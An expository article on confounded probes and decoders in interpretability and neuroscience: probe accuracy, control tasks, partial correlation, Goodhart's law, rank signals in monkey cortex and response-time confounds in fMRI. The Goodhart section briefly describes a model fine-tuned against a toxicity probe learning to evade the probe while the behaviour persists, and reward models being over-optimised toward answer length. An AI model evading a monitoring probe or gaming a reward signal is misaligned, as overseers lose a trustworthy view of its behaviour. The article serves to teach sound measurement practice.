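# Confounded probes and Goodhart-style warnings in interpretability

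## How a probe can score well on the wrong property

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. One of its most common tools is the probe, a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the network's internal activity. Neuroscientists do much the same with brain recordings and call it decoding. In both fields, researchers choose a property in advance, such as a word's part of speech or an item's position in a sequence, and take good predictions on new examples as evidence that the system represents that property.

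Properties often occur together in a dataset. If the polite emails in a collection are mostly the long ones, a probe for politeness can score well by detecting length, and its accuracy won't show which property it detects. Psychologists encountered this problem in their own tests decades before anyone trained a probe on a language model. Some people who work on probes also cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target, but it only partly applies here.

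### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long. This list is called the hidden state, written h, and is a point in a space with one dimension per number. To study a property of a whole text, researchers usually use either the last token's hidden state or the average of the hidden states of all tokens.

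Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the interest in linear methods partly to the observation that, in word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". If a property corresponds to a direction in this way, a very simple probe will find it. The probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state h by its own weight, sums the results and adds a constant b, which gives a score s = w·h + b.

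To train the probe, a researcher runs labeled texts through the network, leaving the network unchanged, and fits w and b so that texts with the property score high and texts without it score low. The usual method is logistic regression, and a cruder method sets w to the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes. The researcher then scores texts not used in the fitting. The probe's success on these texts is the property's decodability, which can be measured by accuracy or by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one (a tie counts half). An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

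*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that people have taken a high probe score to mean that the representation is of good quality, that the information in it is readable or extractable, and sometimes that the network relies on that information. People often use these terms without defining them. In information theory, training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between hidden states and labels, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Any property that correlates with the label in the dataset also shares information with it, so a high estimate cannot distinguish the property the researcher had in mind from the others.

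A low score is just as hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white scored only 62–75%. On the same boards, probes for whether a stone was "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99% at the fourth layer. Only the description of the stones had changed. Lee and colleagues conclude that claims based on probes are meaningful only for a given model, layer, definition of the property and data set.

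### Two scores with one accuracy

One can prove in a few lines that accuracy cannot identify what a probe measures. Call the property the probe should measure the target, T, and any other property it might pick up instead a nuisance, N. For the emails, let T be 1 if the email is polite and 0 if it is rude, and let N be 1 if it is long and 0 if it is short. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) compares a pure score, T, with a mixed score, T + aN, where a is between 0 and 1.

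Under the mixed score, a rude email gets 0 if it is short and a if it is long, while a polite email gets 1 if it is short and 1 + a if it is long. Because a is less than 1, every polite email outranks every rude one. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it is exactly 1 for both the mixed score and the pure one. Padding out a short rude email without changing its tone (a "nuisance edit" in this literature) leaves the pure score at 0 but raises the mixed score to a. If a is 0.9, the padding moves the mixed score nine tenths as far as changing the email from rude to polite would. No test of accuracy on any collection of emails will reveal this sensitivity to length.

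The proof establishes the limits of accuracy as evidence, but only experiments can show how often real probes resemble the mixed score. Using reviews and biographies, Klein finds that probes of equal accuracy can differ several-fold in their sensitivity to a nuisance variable.

The mixed score lacks what measurement theory calls discriminant evidence. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued in 1959 that a test needs this as well as evidence that it agrees with other tests of the same thing. As Klein applies their standard to probes, a politeness score is allowed to correlate with length, since politeness itself may, but it must not depend on length among emails that are equally polite.

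### What the stimuli can separate

A nuisance becomes a confound when it correlates with the target in the researcher's stimuli. The same nuisance can be a confound in one collection and harmless in another. The table compares four ways of choosing 100 polite and 100 rude emails. The last two columns give the AUROC for politeness of a score based only on length and of the mixed score with a = 0.5.

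| Stimuli | Polite, long | Polite, short | Rude, long | Rude, short | Length alone | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Perfectly aliased | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Crossed | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Matched, all long | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the correlated set, a score that does not use tone reaches an AUROC of 0.90, which many papers would report as a success. A mixed score can give length more weight than politeness (a > 1) and still reach 0.99, because it ranks a pair wrongly only when the polite email is short and the rude one is long, which happens in one pair out of a hundred.

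Perfect aliasing is the limiting case, where the target and nuisance properties have the same value on every stimulus. If every polite email is long and every impolite one is short, the labels for "polite" and "long" are identical. No statistical method can separate the two properties using these emails, so the only remedy is to find or write emails in which politeness and length don't always go together.

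In a crossed design, every value of the target occurs equally often with every value of the nuisance. Length alone now predicts tone at chance, and a probe gains little in training by giving it weight. But the mixed score still reaches 1.00, so a researcher who builds a crossed set and reports only accuracy misses half the benefit of building it. A more informative test is to hold tone fixed and check whether, among the polite emails, the score ranks long ones above short ones. The mixed score always does, while the pure score does so only at chance. In the correlated set, any such comparison depends heavily on the only 20 emails that go against the trend, and the aliased set has no such emails.

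Matched stimuli differ in the target property while the nuisance property stays fixed, as when someone rewrites each polite email as a rude one with the same number of words. A probe's success on these pairs shows that politeness can be decoded when length can't help, but not how the probe's score would change if length varied. Writing matched pairs at two different lengths shows that too, and together the pairs form a crossed set.

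Neither design protects against a nuisance variable that nobody thought of. For example, a dataset with fifty emails for each combination of tone and length balances those two properties, but most of the polite emails may still be addressed to strangers.

Attempts to detect whether a language model saw certain texts during training are a practical example close to the aliased row. In WikiMIA, a common benchmark for this task, the texts that count as training data date from before the model's cutoff and the others from after it. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, points out that a probe will use anything that separates two such sets, and cites earlier work in which a classifier with no access to the language model did well on WikiMIA by using differences in topic and style. An existing probe scored 69.8 on WikiMIA, where 50 is chance. It scored 54.0 and 51.9 on models that other researchers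 had deliberately contaminated, with both sets of texts drawn from one source. The models and the amount of exposure also differed, so the date may not explain the whole drop, but Braun reasonably takes the figures as a sign that it explains much of it.

### Removing a nuisance by arithmetic

Researchers often inherit their stimuli and cannot rebuild them. If the target and nuisance are correlated but not aliased, they can try to subtract the nuisance's effect afterwards. They usually do this with the partial correlation, which is the correlation between two variables after subtracting from each the part that a linear regression on a third variable predicts.

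Suppose that human raters have graded each email for politeness on a continuous scale. Let p be the correlation between the probe's score and politeness, q the correlation between the score and length, and r the correlation between politeness and length. The partial correlation of score and politeness, with length removed, is

(p − q × r) / √((1 − q²) × (1 − r²)).

Suppose the probe's score has a correlation of p = 0.80 with politeness and q = 0.90 with length, and politeness and length have a correlation of r = 0.85. The probe looks good if judged by p alone. But length alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 between score and politeness, which leaves 0.035 for the numerator. The denominator is √(0.19 × 0.2775), or about 0.23, so the partial correlation is about 0.15. Politeness accounts for 64% of the variance in the score, but only about 2% of the variance that length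 leaves unexplained. Exchanging politeness and length in the formula gives about 0.70, so the probe mostly measures length.

The partial correlation is sensitive to small changes in its inputs, because the top of the fraction is a small difference between two large numbers. Had the correlation between politeness and length been 0.80 instead of 0.85, the partial correlation would have been 0.31, twice as high. If a researcher measures the nuisance imperfectly, for example by counting words when the probe responds to the number of tokens, some of the effect of length remains and is attributed to politeness. The method also removes only linear relations, so a score that jumps once an email passes 200 words will still partly depend on length. With perfect aliasing, r is 1, p equals q, and the formula gives zero divided by zero, so it cannot separate politeness from length.

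### Control tasks and what they control for

High accuracy may also come from the probe itself. A classifier with enough parameters and training data can learn a task from almost any input that identifies the words, even if the network has done nothing useful with them. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, and it is still in use.

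Their main example was predicting English part-of-speech tags, 45 in all, from the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, whatever the context. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can learn the task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a probe has low selectivity, much of its accuracy on the real task could come from memorising.

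| Probe and representation | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multi-layer, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multi-layer with a smaller hidden layer, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network over ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The five rows are nearly indistinguishable on the real tags but far apart on the random tags, where the multi-layer probe with its default settings gets nearly everything right even though the labels are meaningless. Layer 1 is better than layer 2 by 0.6 points on accuracy, but layer 2 is better by 5.4 points on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, and that probes recover word identity more easily from layer 1 because it is closer to the input.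 If so, their control exposed word identity as a confound, which it could do because it assigns the random tags by word identity.

Researchers have raised objections to control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random labels do not resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it the same label every time, so the ideal model for the task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the premise that control accuracy depends only on the probe. In its experiments, control accuracy fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained language model, so the hidden states must have contributed too. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences.

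The main limitation of random labels here is that they can't reveal a confound in the stimuli. If we label each of the correlated emails at random according to its opening word, a probe that measures only length gets about 50% of these labels right, because they are unrelated to length. It gets 90% of the real labels right, so its selectivity is 40 points, even though it has learned nothing about politeness. Randomising the labels removes their relation to the target and to every confound, so a probe that reads either one fails the control task and is counted as selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, therefore claims too much when it takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". High selectivity is evidence against memorising, but it is equally compatible with a probe that reads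 the target and one that reads a good correlate.

One can repair the control by keeping the suspected nuisance in it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state leads to success or failure on a question. The success rate differs between the positions the states come from, so a probe could score well by identifying a state's position and predicting that position's average. One of the paper's controls, following Hewitt and Liang, gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. This keeps each position's exact success rate, so a probe that uses only position does as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest beat this stricter control, by 0.284 AUROC on average for one model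 and 0.263 for the other. This is good evidence that position isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't test for any other nuisance.

Braun asks for a second baseline alongside the random labels, the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts. For the correlated emails, this would be a word count, which gets 90% without any language model, so a probe that also gets 90% adds nothing. A probe that beats the word count is harder to interpret, because the mixed score beats it comfortably and still changes with length.

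Researchers often treat one accuracy figure as the answer to three separate questions: whether the property is decodable, whether the probe responds to that property or to a correlate, and whether the system uses the property. Held-out accuracy answers the first, with a control task to account for memorisation. Crossed and matched stimuli, partial correlations and nuisance edits provide evidence on the second. The third requires intervening on the hidden states and observing the output. Belinkov describes cases in which removing a highly decodable property did little harm to a model's performance. The three answers can differ in any combination. For example, a network may encode both politeness and length without using either.

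### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", a sentence that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes. The better-known wording came two decades later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell, the psychologist behind the 1959 paper on discriminant evidence, arrived at a similar law in the 1970s. He argued that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more it will be corrupted and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor.

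David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In the regressional kind, the measure is an imperfect proxy for the goal, so selecting on the measure means selecting partly on the difference between the two. A basketball club that drafted players by height alone would have this problem. In the extremal kind, selection reaches values so unusual that the measure no longer has its usual relation to the goal. In the causal kind, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. In the adversarial kind, someone games the measure.

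Causal Goodhart most closely resembles a confounded probe. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates it with a model that grades answers. Suppose good answers tend to be long because informative answers are both good and long. As in the email example, the model may learn the confound, in this case by rewarding length. Anyone who then selects answers by grade will get longer answers that are no better.

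Goodhart's law, however, describes a measure that worked until someone optimised for it. A probe that detects length but is labelled a politeness probe is mislabelled from the day it is trained, even if nobody optimises for its score and length still correlates with politeness in the emails. Optimisation can expose the mistake. If a company paid its staff by the probe's score, they would soon be sending long, rude emails. Testing the probe on new emails from an office that writes more briefly would expose the mistake equally well.

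A score can also be confounded without producing the Goodhart effect. The mixed score T + 0.5N fails as a measure of politeness alone, but the emails that score highest on it are all polite, provided that the collection contains any polite emails. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Long-tailed discrepancies favour the law. The email example agrees with this analysis, since the discrepancy in the mixed score is 0.5N, which has no tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) likewise grades the effect by its strength instead of assuming that it always occurs.

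Probing involves optimisation pressure at two points, on a different measure at each. The first is when a researcher tries many probes at many layers and reports the most accurate. Here the measure is accuracy and the goal is a valid probe. The best score is partly due to luck, which is the regressional mechanism, and Braun criticises the contamination probe that did well on WikiMIA because its layer was chosen this way without correction. The score may also be partly due to a confound. Selection by accuracy would have picked layer 1 of ELMo, where word identity was easier to read, and Klein found that such selection tended to pick probes with more nuisance sensitivity than a rule that took the nuisance into account. In such cases the confound already exists, and the search favours the probes that rely on it most.

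Training a model on a probe's output, for instance to lower its toxicity score, puts far more pressure on the probe because the model can change in response. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) warns that the model may learn to evade the probe while the behaviour persists, and reasonably calls this an instance of Goodhart's law. A confound would presumably make evasion easier, since the model could lower its score by changing only the confounding property.

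## Order, sequence length and reward in monkey frontal cortex

When a monkey makes a sequence of movements, many neurons in its frontal cortex fire more at one step than at the others. One neuron may fire most before the first of three eye movements, and another before the third. Neuroscientists call this rank selectivity and commonly take it to mean that the neurons represent ordinal position. In the terms used for probes, rank is the target and the neuron's firing rate is the score.

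Berdyyeva and Olson (2010), in *Rank Signals in Four Areas of Macaque Frontal Cortex*, recorded from four areas and found rank-selective neurons in all of them, meaning neurons that fire most at a particular position in a sequence. The supplementary motor area (SMA) and the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA) in front of it help to plan movements, and the supplementary eye field (SEF) helps to plan eye movements. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is associated with working memory, had fewer rank-selective neurons than the other three. Neurons fired most at the same rank whether the monkey selected actions or objects in order, so their activity can't depend only on a particular movement or picture. But time passed and reward approached in both tasks, so the neurons may have been responding to either of these rather than to rank.

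### What a fixed sequence cannot separate

If a monkey makes three eye movements, one per second, and then gets a drink, the steps begin 0, 1 and 2 seconds into the trial and 3, 2 and 1 seconds before the drink. Rank therefore has a correlation of 1 with elapsed time and −1 with time to reward, so the three variables are perfectly aliased. A neuron whose firing grows with the monkey's anticipation of the drink will fire least at the first step and most at the third, as a neuron selective for the third rank might. More trials of the same kind won't distinguish the two neurons.

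Neurons that fire most at the middle step seem less likely to reflect reward anticipation, which presumably rises throughout the trial. But they may instead respond to a particular moment, such as one second after the start. The steps vary a little in duration, which weakens the correlation between rank and time but does not remove it. Both alternatives are plausible because earlier recordings in these frontal areas had found some neurons sensitive to reward and others sensitive to the passage of time.

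### Measuring reward and time in tasks of their own

Berdyyeva and Olson (2011), in *Relation of ordinal position signals to the expectation of reward*, studied the four areas again using three tasks. The first was an ordinary serial order task, in which the monkey made a series of saccades (rapid eye movements) in three specified directions. Rank, time and anticipation increased together in this task.

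In the variable reward task, a cue early in the trial indicated whether the reward at the end would be large or small. Comparing the two kinds of trial at the same moment shows how a neuron responds to anticipated reward when elapsed time is the same. In the long delay task, the monkey kept its eyes still for about as long as an average serial order trial lasted, with no steps to count. If a neuron's apparent rank signal came from anticipation or elapsed time, it should also have appeared in one of these two tasks.

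Rank signals correlated partly with sensitivity to elapsed time, most strongly in the pre-SMA, and with sensitivity to anticipated reward, most strongly in the SMA and SEF. The reward correlation fits the earlier recordings, in which SMA and SEF neurons favoured late ranks, as expected if anticipation contributed to their firing. But time and reward could not fully explain rank selectivity in any of the four areas.

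Some of the apparent rank signal is therefore a response to time or reward, but the rest is not necessarily a response to rank. Because every sequence had three saccades, a neuron's activity could instead reflect the number of saccades left to make. Such a neuron need not respond to the size of the reward or to a long wait without saccades, so it could pass both controls and still look selective for rank.

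*Intracortical microstimulation of supplementary eye field impairs ability of monkeys to make serially ordered saccades* reports that monkeys got worse at looking at three objects in a fixed order when researchers passed small electric currents through the SEF. This is evidence that the monkeys use the SEF for the task, but it doesn't show that they use its rank signals, because the current also disturbs any other signals the same neurons carry.

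### Counting up or counting down

In another experiment, monkeys made series of hand movements in response to visual instructions while researchers recorded from the SMA and pre-SMA. The number of movements varied from trial to trial. In both areas, neurons' activity varied with the number of movements remaining before the reward more often than with ordinal position. If every sequence had been the same length, both kinds of neuron would have looked selective for ordinal position.

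To see how varying the length helps, we can take one sequence of each length from one to three and count the steps that remain after the current one.

| Sequence length | Rank | Steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the length-three sequence alone, rank runs 1, 2, 3 while steps remaining run 2, 1, 0, so their correlation is −1. Over all six steps, rank averages 5/3 and steps remaining average 2/3. Each has a variance of 5/9 and their covariance is −5/18, so their correlation is −0.5.

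The confound is still substantial, because the firing of a pure countdown neuron, which rises as fewer steps remain, would have a correlation of 0.5 with rank. But two comparisons are now possible that weren't before. The three first steps share a rank but differ in steps remaining, so only a countdown neuron's firing changes across them. The three last steps all have no steps remaining but differ in rank, so only a rank neuron's firing changes.

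A researcher could remove the correlation between rank and steps remaining by analysing only the first step of one, the first of two, the second of two and the second of three, in equal numbers. Ranks 1 and 2 would then each occur equally often with 0 and 1 steps remaining, which makes a crossed design. However, these sequences have lengths 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the confound moves to length, which has a correlation of about 0.71 with rank and the same with steps remaining.

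It has to go somewhere, because of an identity:

steps remaining = length − rank.

Any two of rank, sequence length and steps remaining determine the third, so no design can vary all three independently. If length is held constant, rank and steps remaining have a correlation of −1, and if rank is held constant, length and steps remaining have a correlation of 1.

Length equals rank plus steps remaining, which also limits what a regression can recover. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is a × rank + b × remaining + c × length, plus a constant. The same rate equals (a + c) × rank + (b + c) × remaining, plus the same constant, so the data can determine the two sums but not a, b and c separately. For example, a neuron that loses one spike for every step remaining can also be described as gaining one spike per rank and losing one per unit of length. "Countdown" is the simpler description and usually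 the sensible one, but the recordings would be identical under either.

The claim that neurons in the SMA and pre-SMA distinguish the stages of a sequence has held up well. However, their activity more often matched a count from the end of the sequence than a count from the start, so counting from the start fails as a general account, though it may still describe some of the neurons.

### Reward schedules in anterior cingulate cortex

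The number of steps remaining matters to a monkey largely because a reward comes after them. The anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal area involved in processing reward, is a useful comparison because neurons there can change their firing step by step even when the monkey has no order to remember. Toda, Sugase-Miyamoto and colleagues (2012), in *Differential Encoding of Factors Influencing Predicted Reward Value*, recorded from 308 neurons in its rostral (front) part in two monkeys. To earn water, a monkey had to complete a run of identical trials, releasing a bar each time a red square turned green. Runs were one to four trials long for one monkey and one to three for the other.

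The researchers paired each reward size (one, two or three drops) with each run length. A visual cue at the top of the screen grew longer as the reward approached, and its brightness indicated the number of drops. In a second condition, the runs and rewards continued as before, but the cue's length and brightness were random.

With the informative cue, firing depended strongly on how near the reward was but carried almost no information about its size. Some neurons fired progressively more through the run and others progressively less. With the random cue, firing carried little information about the reward's nearness or size until the reward arrived, when it reflected both. In earlier recordings, about a third of anterior cingulate neurons showed much the same pattern, and their gradual change in firing disappeared when the cue was random.

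Rank and elapsed time advance through a run whether or not the cue is informative. A neuron that responded automatically to either should have kept its gradual change under the random cue, so the loss of that change is good evidence against both explanations. It is weaker evidence that the neurons respond to expected reward, since a neuron that responded only to the cue's length would also stop predicting the reward once that length was random. The cue's meaning did matter to the monkeys, who made fewer errors as the reward approached and as its size increased, but only when the cue was informative. Toda and colleagues tested 85 of the neurons in both conditions, 75 of them in one monkey, so the comparison of neurons depends mostly on a single animal.

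These neurons also show that comparing large and small rewards is an incomplete test for reward expectation. A neuron that responds to how near a reward is, but not to its size, would show no effect of reward in such a test. Berdyyeva and Olson's long delay task partly addresses this problem, because reward also came closer during the delay, though only in time and not in completed steps. They recorded from other areas, where sensitivity to nearness and sensitivity to size may occur together more often.

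Hiding the length of a run can avoid the identity only if the lengths are chosen carefully, because a monkey can still respond to the number of steps it expects. If runs of one, two, three and four trials are equally likely, an animal that counts should expect 1.5 further trials during the first, 1 during the second, 0.5 during the third and none during the fourth. Its expectation falls by half a trial with each rank, so the correlation is −1 again. Toda and colleagues' monkeys made about equally few errors at every stage under the random cue, which gives no sign that they were counting. A safer design would end the sequence with the same probability after every step. If that probability is one third, the expected number of further steps is two at every rank. Elapsed time would still rise with rank, so the researcher would also need to vary the pauses between steps.

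### Rank against reward in learned lists

Rank can also mean an item's place in a learned list, which can be unrelated to the stage of a trial. Psychologists study this with transitive inference, the ability to conclude that A comes before C after learning that A comes before B and B before C. An animal sees two pictures at a time and earns a reward for choosing the one that comes earlier in a hidden order. Each trial involves only one choice, so the pictures' ranks don't determine how much time has passed or how many steps remain. Reward is still a confound, because earlier pictures are correct more often, so choosing them earns more reward on average.

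In *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019) taught four macaques lists of seven pictures, A to G. The monkeys trained on only the six pairs of neighbouring pictures and were tested on all 21 possible pairs. Under the "reverse gradient", pictures later in the list earned more water. A correct choice of A earned one drop, B two, and so on up to six for F. G was never correct. Under the "concordant gradient", A earned six drops and F one.

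During training with the reverse gradient, A is always correct and earns one drop. B earns two drops when it is correct against C and none when it is wrong against A, so it averages one drop for a monkey that still chooses at random. By the same reasoning, C averages 1.5 drops, D 2, E 2.5 and F 3. The wrong picture has the higher average in four of the six pairs, and a monkey that went by those averages would choose C over B, D over C, E over D and F over E.

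The monkeys nevertheless performed above chance by the end of training and throughout testing. Jensen and colleagues gave the same task to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each choice from past rewards. A version tuned to maximise reward was nearly perfect under the concordant gradient and slightly below chance under the reverse one. No parameter setting got Q-learning above 60% under the reverse gradient, even after almost 2,000 trials with all the pairs.

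Reward affected the monkeys, who learned more slowly under the reverse gradient and were less accurate in testing. Their early choices fitted expected reward better than list position. By the third training session, evenly spaced list positions gave the better fit, although the order inferred from their choices still put A in the wrong place. This is strong behavioural evidence that monkeys can learn rank even when it conflicts with reward, but Jensen and colleagues inferred the internal order from the pattern of errors, without recording from neurons.

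In *Learned Representation of Implied Serial Order in Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Munoz, Jensen and colleagues (2020) recorded during transitive inference, though in parietal rather than frontal cortex. They made 142 recordings in two monkeys, with a new list of seven pictures in every session. They compared firing with the sum of the two ranks in each pair of pictures and with the difference between them. These two numbers are uncorrelated over all 21 pairs, because every pair near the start of the list has a mirror-image pair near the end with the same difference. The measured correlation averaged 0.0005 across sessions. Firing varied with both, and in most neurons the sum explained more of the variance than the difference did.

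The recordings also had a control for the pictures' appearance. Before learning, when the pictures appeared one at a time, the neurons showed no more preference among them than shuffled labels would produce. A preference emerged during the first 250 trials with pairs and was gone afterwards, when performance had levelled off. A response to colour or shape alone should have been present before learning. Reward is harder to rule out as an explanation for the neurons' apparent response to the difference in rank, because that difference had a correlation of about 0.6 with accuracy in each monkey. Pairs further apart in the list were easier and earned rewards more often, so a neuron that responded to the chance of a reward could appear to respond to the difference in rank.

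### Several ranks at one moment

The best evidence for rank in frontal cortex comes from sequences that monkeys hold in memory. While a list is being shown, rank is confounded with elapsed time, because the third item necessarily arrives later than the first. *Encoding of serial order in working memory* (2018) found neurons in motor, premotor and prefrontal cortex whose activity depended on serial order, and concluded that potential confounds could not account for the effects. A stronger comparison is possible once the list is complete, because the monkey is then remembering all the items at once, so elapsed time and the approaching reward are the same for each item.

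*Flexible control of sequence working memory in the macaque frontal cortex* (Chen et al., 2024) describes recordings from this period, late in the delay before the monkey responds. Prefrontal activity separated into subspaces, which are sets of directions in the space of all the neurons' firing rates. Each rank had its own subspace, which held the location of the item at that rank. A decoder can therefore read the first location from one subspace and the second from another at the same instant, so neither elapsed time nor anticipation of reward can explain the difference between the two readouts.

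The items still differ in how long ago the monkey saw them. In *Mental programming of spatial sequences in working memory*, Tian, Chen and colleagues had monkeys memorise a sequence of locations and then keep it in order or reverse it, depending on a cue. After a cue to reverse, the items moved between the rank subspaces, and two more subspaces appeared temporarily during the reversal. If each subspace had held whatever the monkey saw at a certain time, the items should have stayed where they were, because reversing a list in memory doesn't change when each item appeared.

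Of the claims about rank in frontal cortex, this one has held up under the strictest test separating rank from other properties. It concerns the positions of items in a remembered order, and doesn't establish that a neuron firing at the third movement of a sequence is responding to "third". The test also doesn't separate an item's rank from how soon the monkey will act on it. When a monkey reports a sequence in the order it has prepared, the first determines the second, so subspaces for "first" and "second" could equally be subspaces for "next" and "after that".

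## Task rule and response time in brain imaging

The researchers who recorded from monkeys could change the length of a sequence or the size of a reward before the experiment began, but response time depends on the participant. Researchers learn whether people answer more slowly in one condition than in another only after collecting the data. By then they can't change the stimuli, so they can only discard some of the data, subtract the effect of response time, or split the data differently for training and testing.

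Response time is a serious confound in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. The blood response often grows with the duration of stimulation. *Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies* (Taylor, Rastle and Davis, 2014) points out that it should therefore also grow with the time a person spends on a task. Two conditions can then produce different signals just because one takes longer. In one analysis the paper describes, activity in frontal and parietal cortex rose with response time in tasks as different as working memory, emotional processing and decision making. *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter* (2009) cites a survey which found that only 9% of 170 fMRI studies had explicitly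 modelled response time.

### Two people with opposite difficulties

Suppose people in a scanner switch between two rules. Under rule A they press the left button for red and the right button for green, and under rule B they do the reverse. A researcher wants to know which brain regions represent the current rule. The conventional analysis takes the difference in a voxel's signal between the two rules and averages it over participants. Multivariate pattern analysis instead trains a decoder to identify the rule from the pattern across many voxels. Researchers usually train a separate decoder for each participant and then average the accuracies.

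Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, argue that the second procedure admits confounds that the first removes. For example, suppose a brain region doesn't represent the rule and responds only to the time spent on a trial. Of two participants, one finds rule A harder and the other finds rule B harder. The region's signal varies around the averages below with a standard deviation of 1.

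| | Signal, rule A | Signal, rule B | A − B | Decoding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First participant (slower on A) | 10 | 8 | +2 | 84% |
| Second participant (slower on B) | 8 | 10 | −2 | 84% |
| Average | 9 | 9 | 0 | 84% |

For the first participant, the decoder learns that a signal above 9 means rule A, and for the second, that it means rule B. It is right on 84% of trials in both cases. The differences of +2 and −2 cancel in the average, but the accuracies don't, because accuracy measures only how well the decoder separates the two rules, not which rule has the higher signal. The average response times are equal for the two rules, so they can't be used to detect the problem either.

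*fMRI*, Neuroskeptic's blog post on the paper, gives a more everyday example. Someone who had an apple for breakfast may find it easier to imagine apples than bananas, and someone who had a banana may find the reverse. A region that responds to mental effort would then respond differently to imagining the two fruits in both people. Differences in boredom or annoyance could have the same effect.

Experimenters commonly balance such differences across participants, for instance by having half of them learn rule A first. This works for the conventional analysis because balanced effects average to zero. Decoding ignores the direction of each participant's effect, so the opposite confounds in the two halves don't cancel. It ignores direction because two people may represent the same rule with opposite changes in a given voxel, which an analysis that required the direction to match would miss.

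### The rule experiment and the reply

Todd and colleagues tested the argument on new fMRI data from a task with two rules. The conventional analysis found no rule representations, but decoding appeared to find them in prefrontal cortex, as it had in several recent papers by others. Response times differed between the rules for individuals but not for the group as a whole. After Todd and colleagues controlled for these differences, the decoding results disappeared.

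Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, replied with rule data of their own. They compared two ways of removing response time and found that its effect on rule decoding was negligible either way. They accept that decoding detects more kinds of difference than the conventional analysis, including unwanted ones, and that researchers must therefore think harder about what differs between their conditions. But they don't see this as a reason to return to a less sensitive method.

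The two results are compatible, since Todd and colleagues showed only that response time can account for apparent rule decoding, not that it always does. Later checks have mostly supported the decoding results. *Hierarchical Representation of Multistep Tasks in Multiple-Demand and Default Mode Networks* (2020) added differences in response time to its model of the differences between neural patterns. They explained no unique variance, and including them left the main findings on tasks, steps and items unchanged.

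*Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* (2025) tested more directly whether response time could explain a decoder's accuracy. People answered more slowly about themselves than about another person, and a decoder for medial prefrontal cortex distinguished the two conditions with 63.14% accuracy. If that decoder had relied on response time, a second one trained to separate slow blocks of trials from fast ones should also have worked. The second decoder reached only 51.71%, which was not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence against response time as the explanation, provided that the slow and fast blocks differed in response time at least as much as the two conditions did.

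### When response time is part of the process

Whether to remove response time depends on why it differs. If one rule takes longer because a participant happened to practise it less, the delay is unrelated to which rule is in force, and a researcher looking for the rule should remove it. But if people are slow on some trials because the rule is harder to retrieve or its neural representation is weak, response time is a consequence of the process under study, and removing it also removes part of the signal. According to Taylor and colleagues, some researchers consider neural differences most informative when they are independent of response time, while others treat response time as a measure of key cognitive processes.

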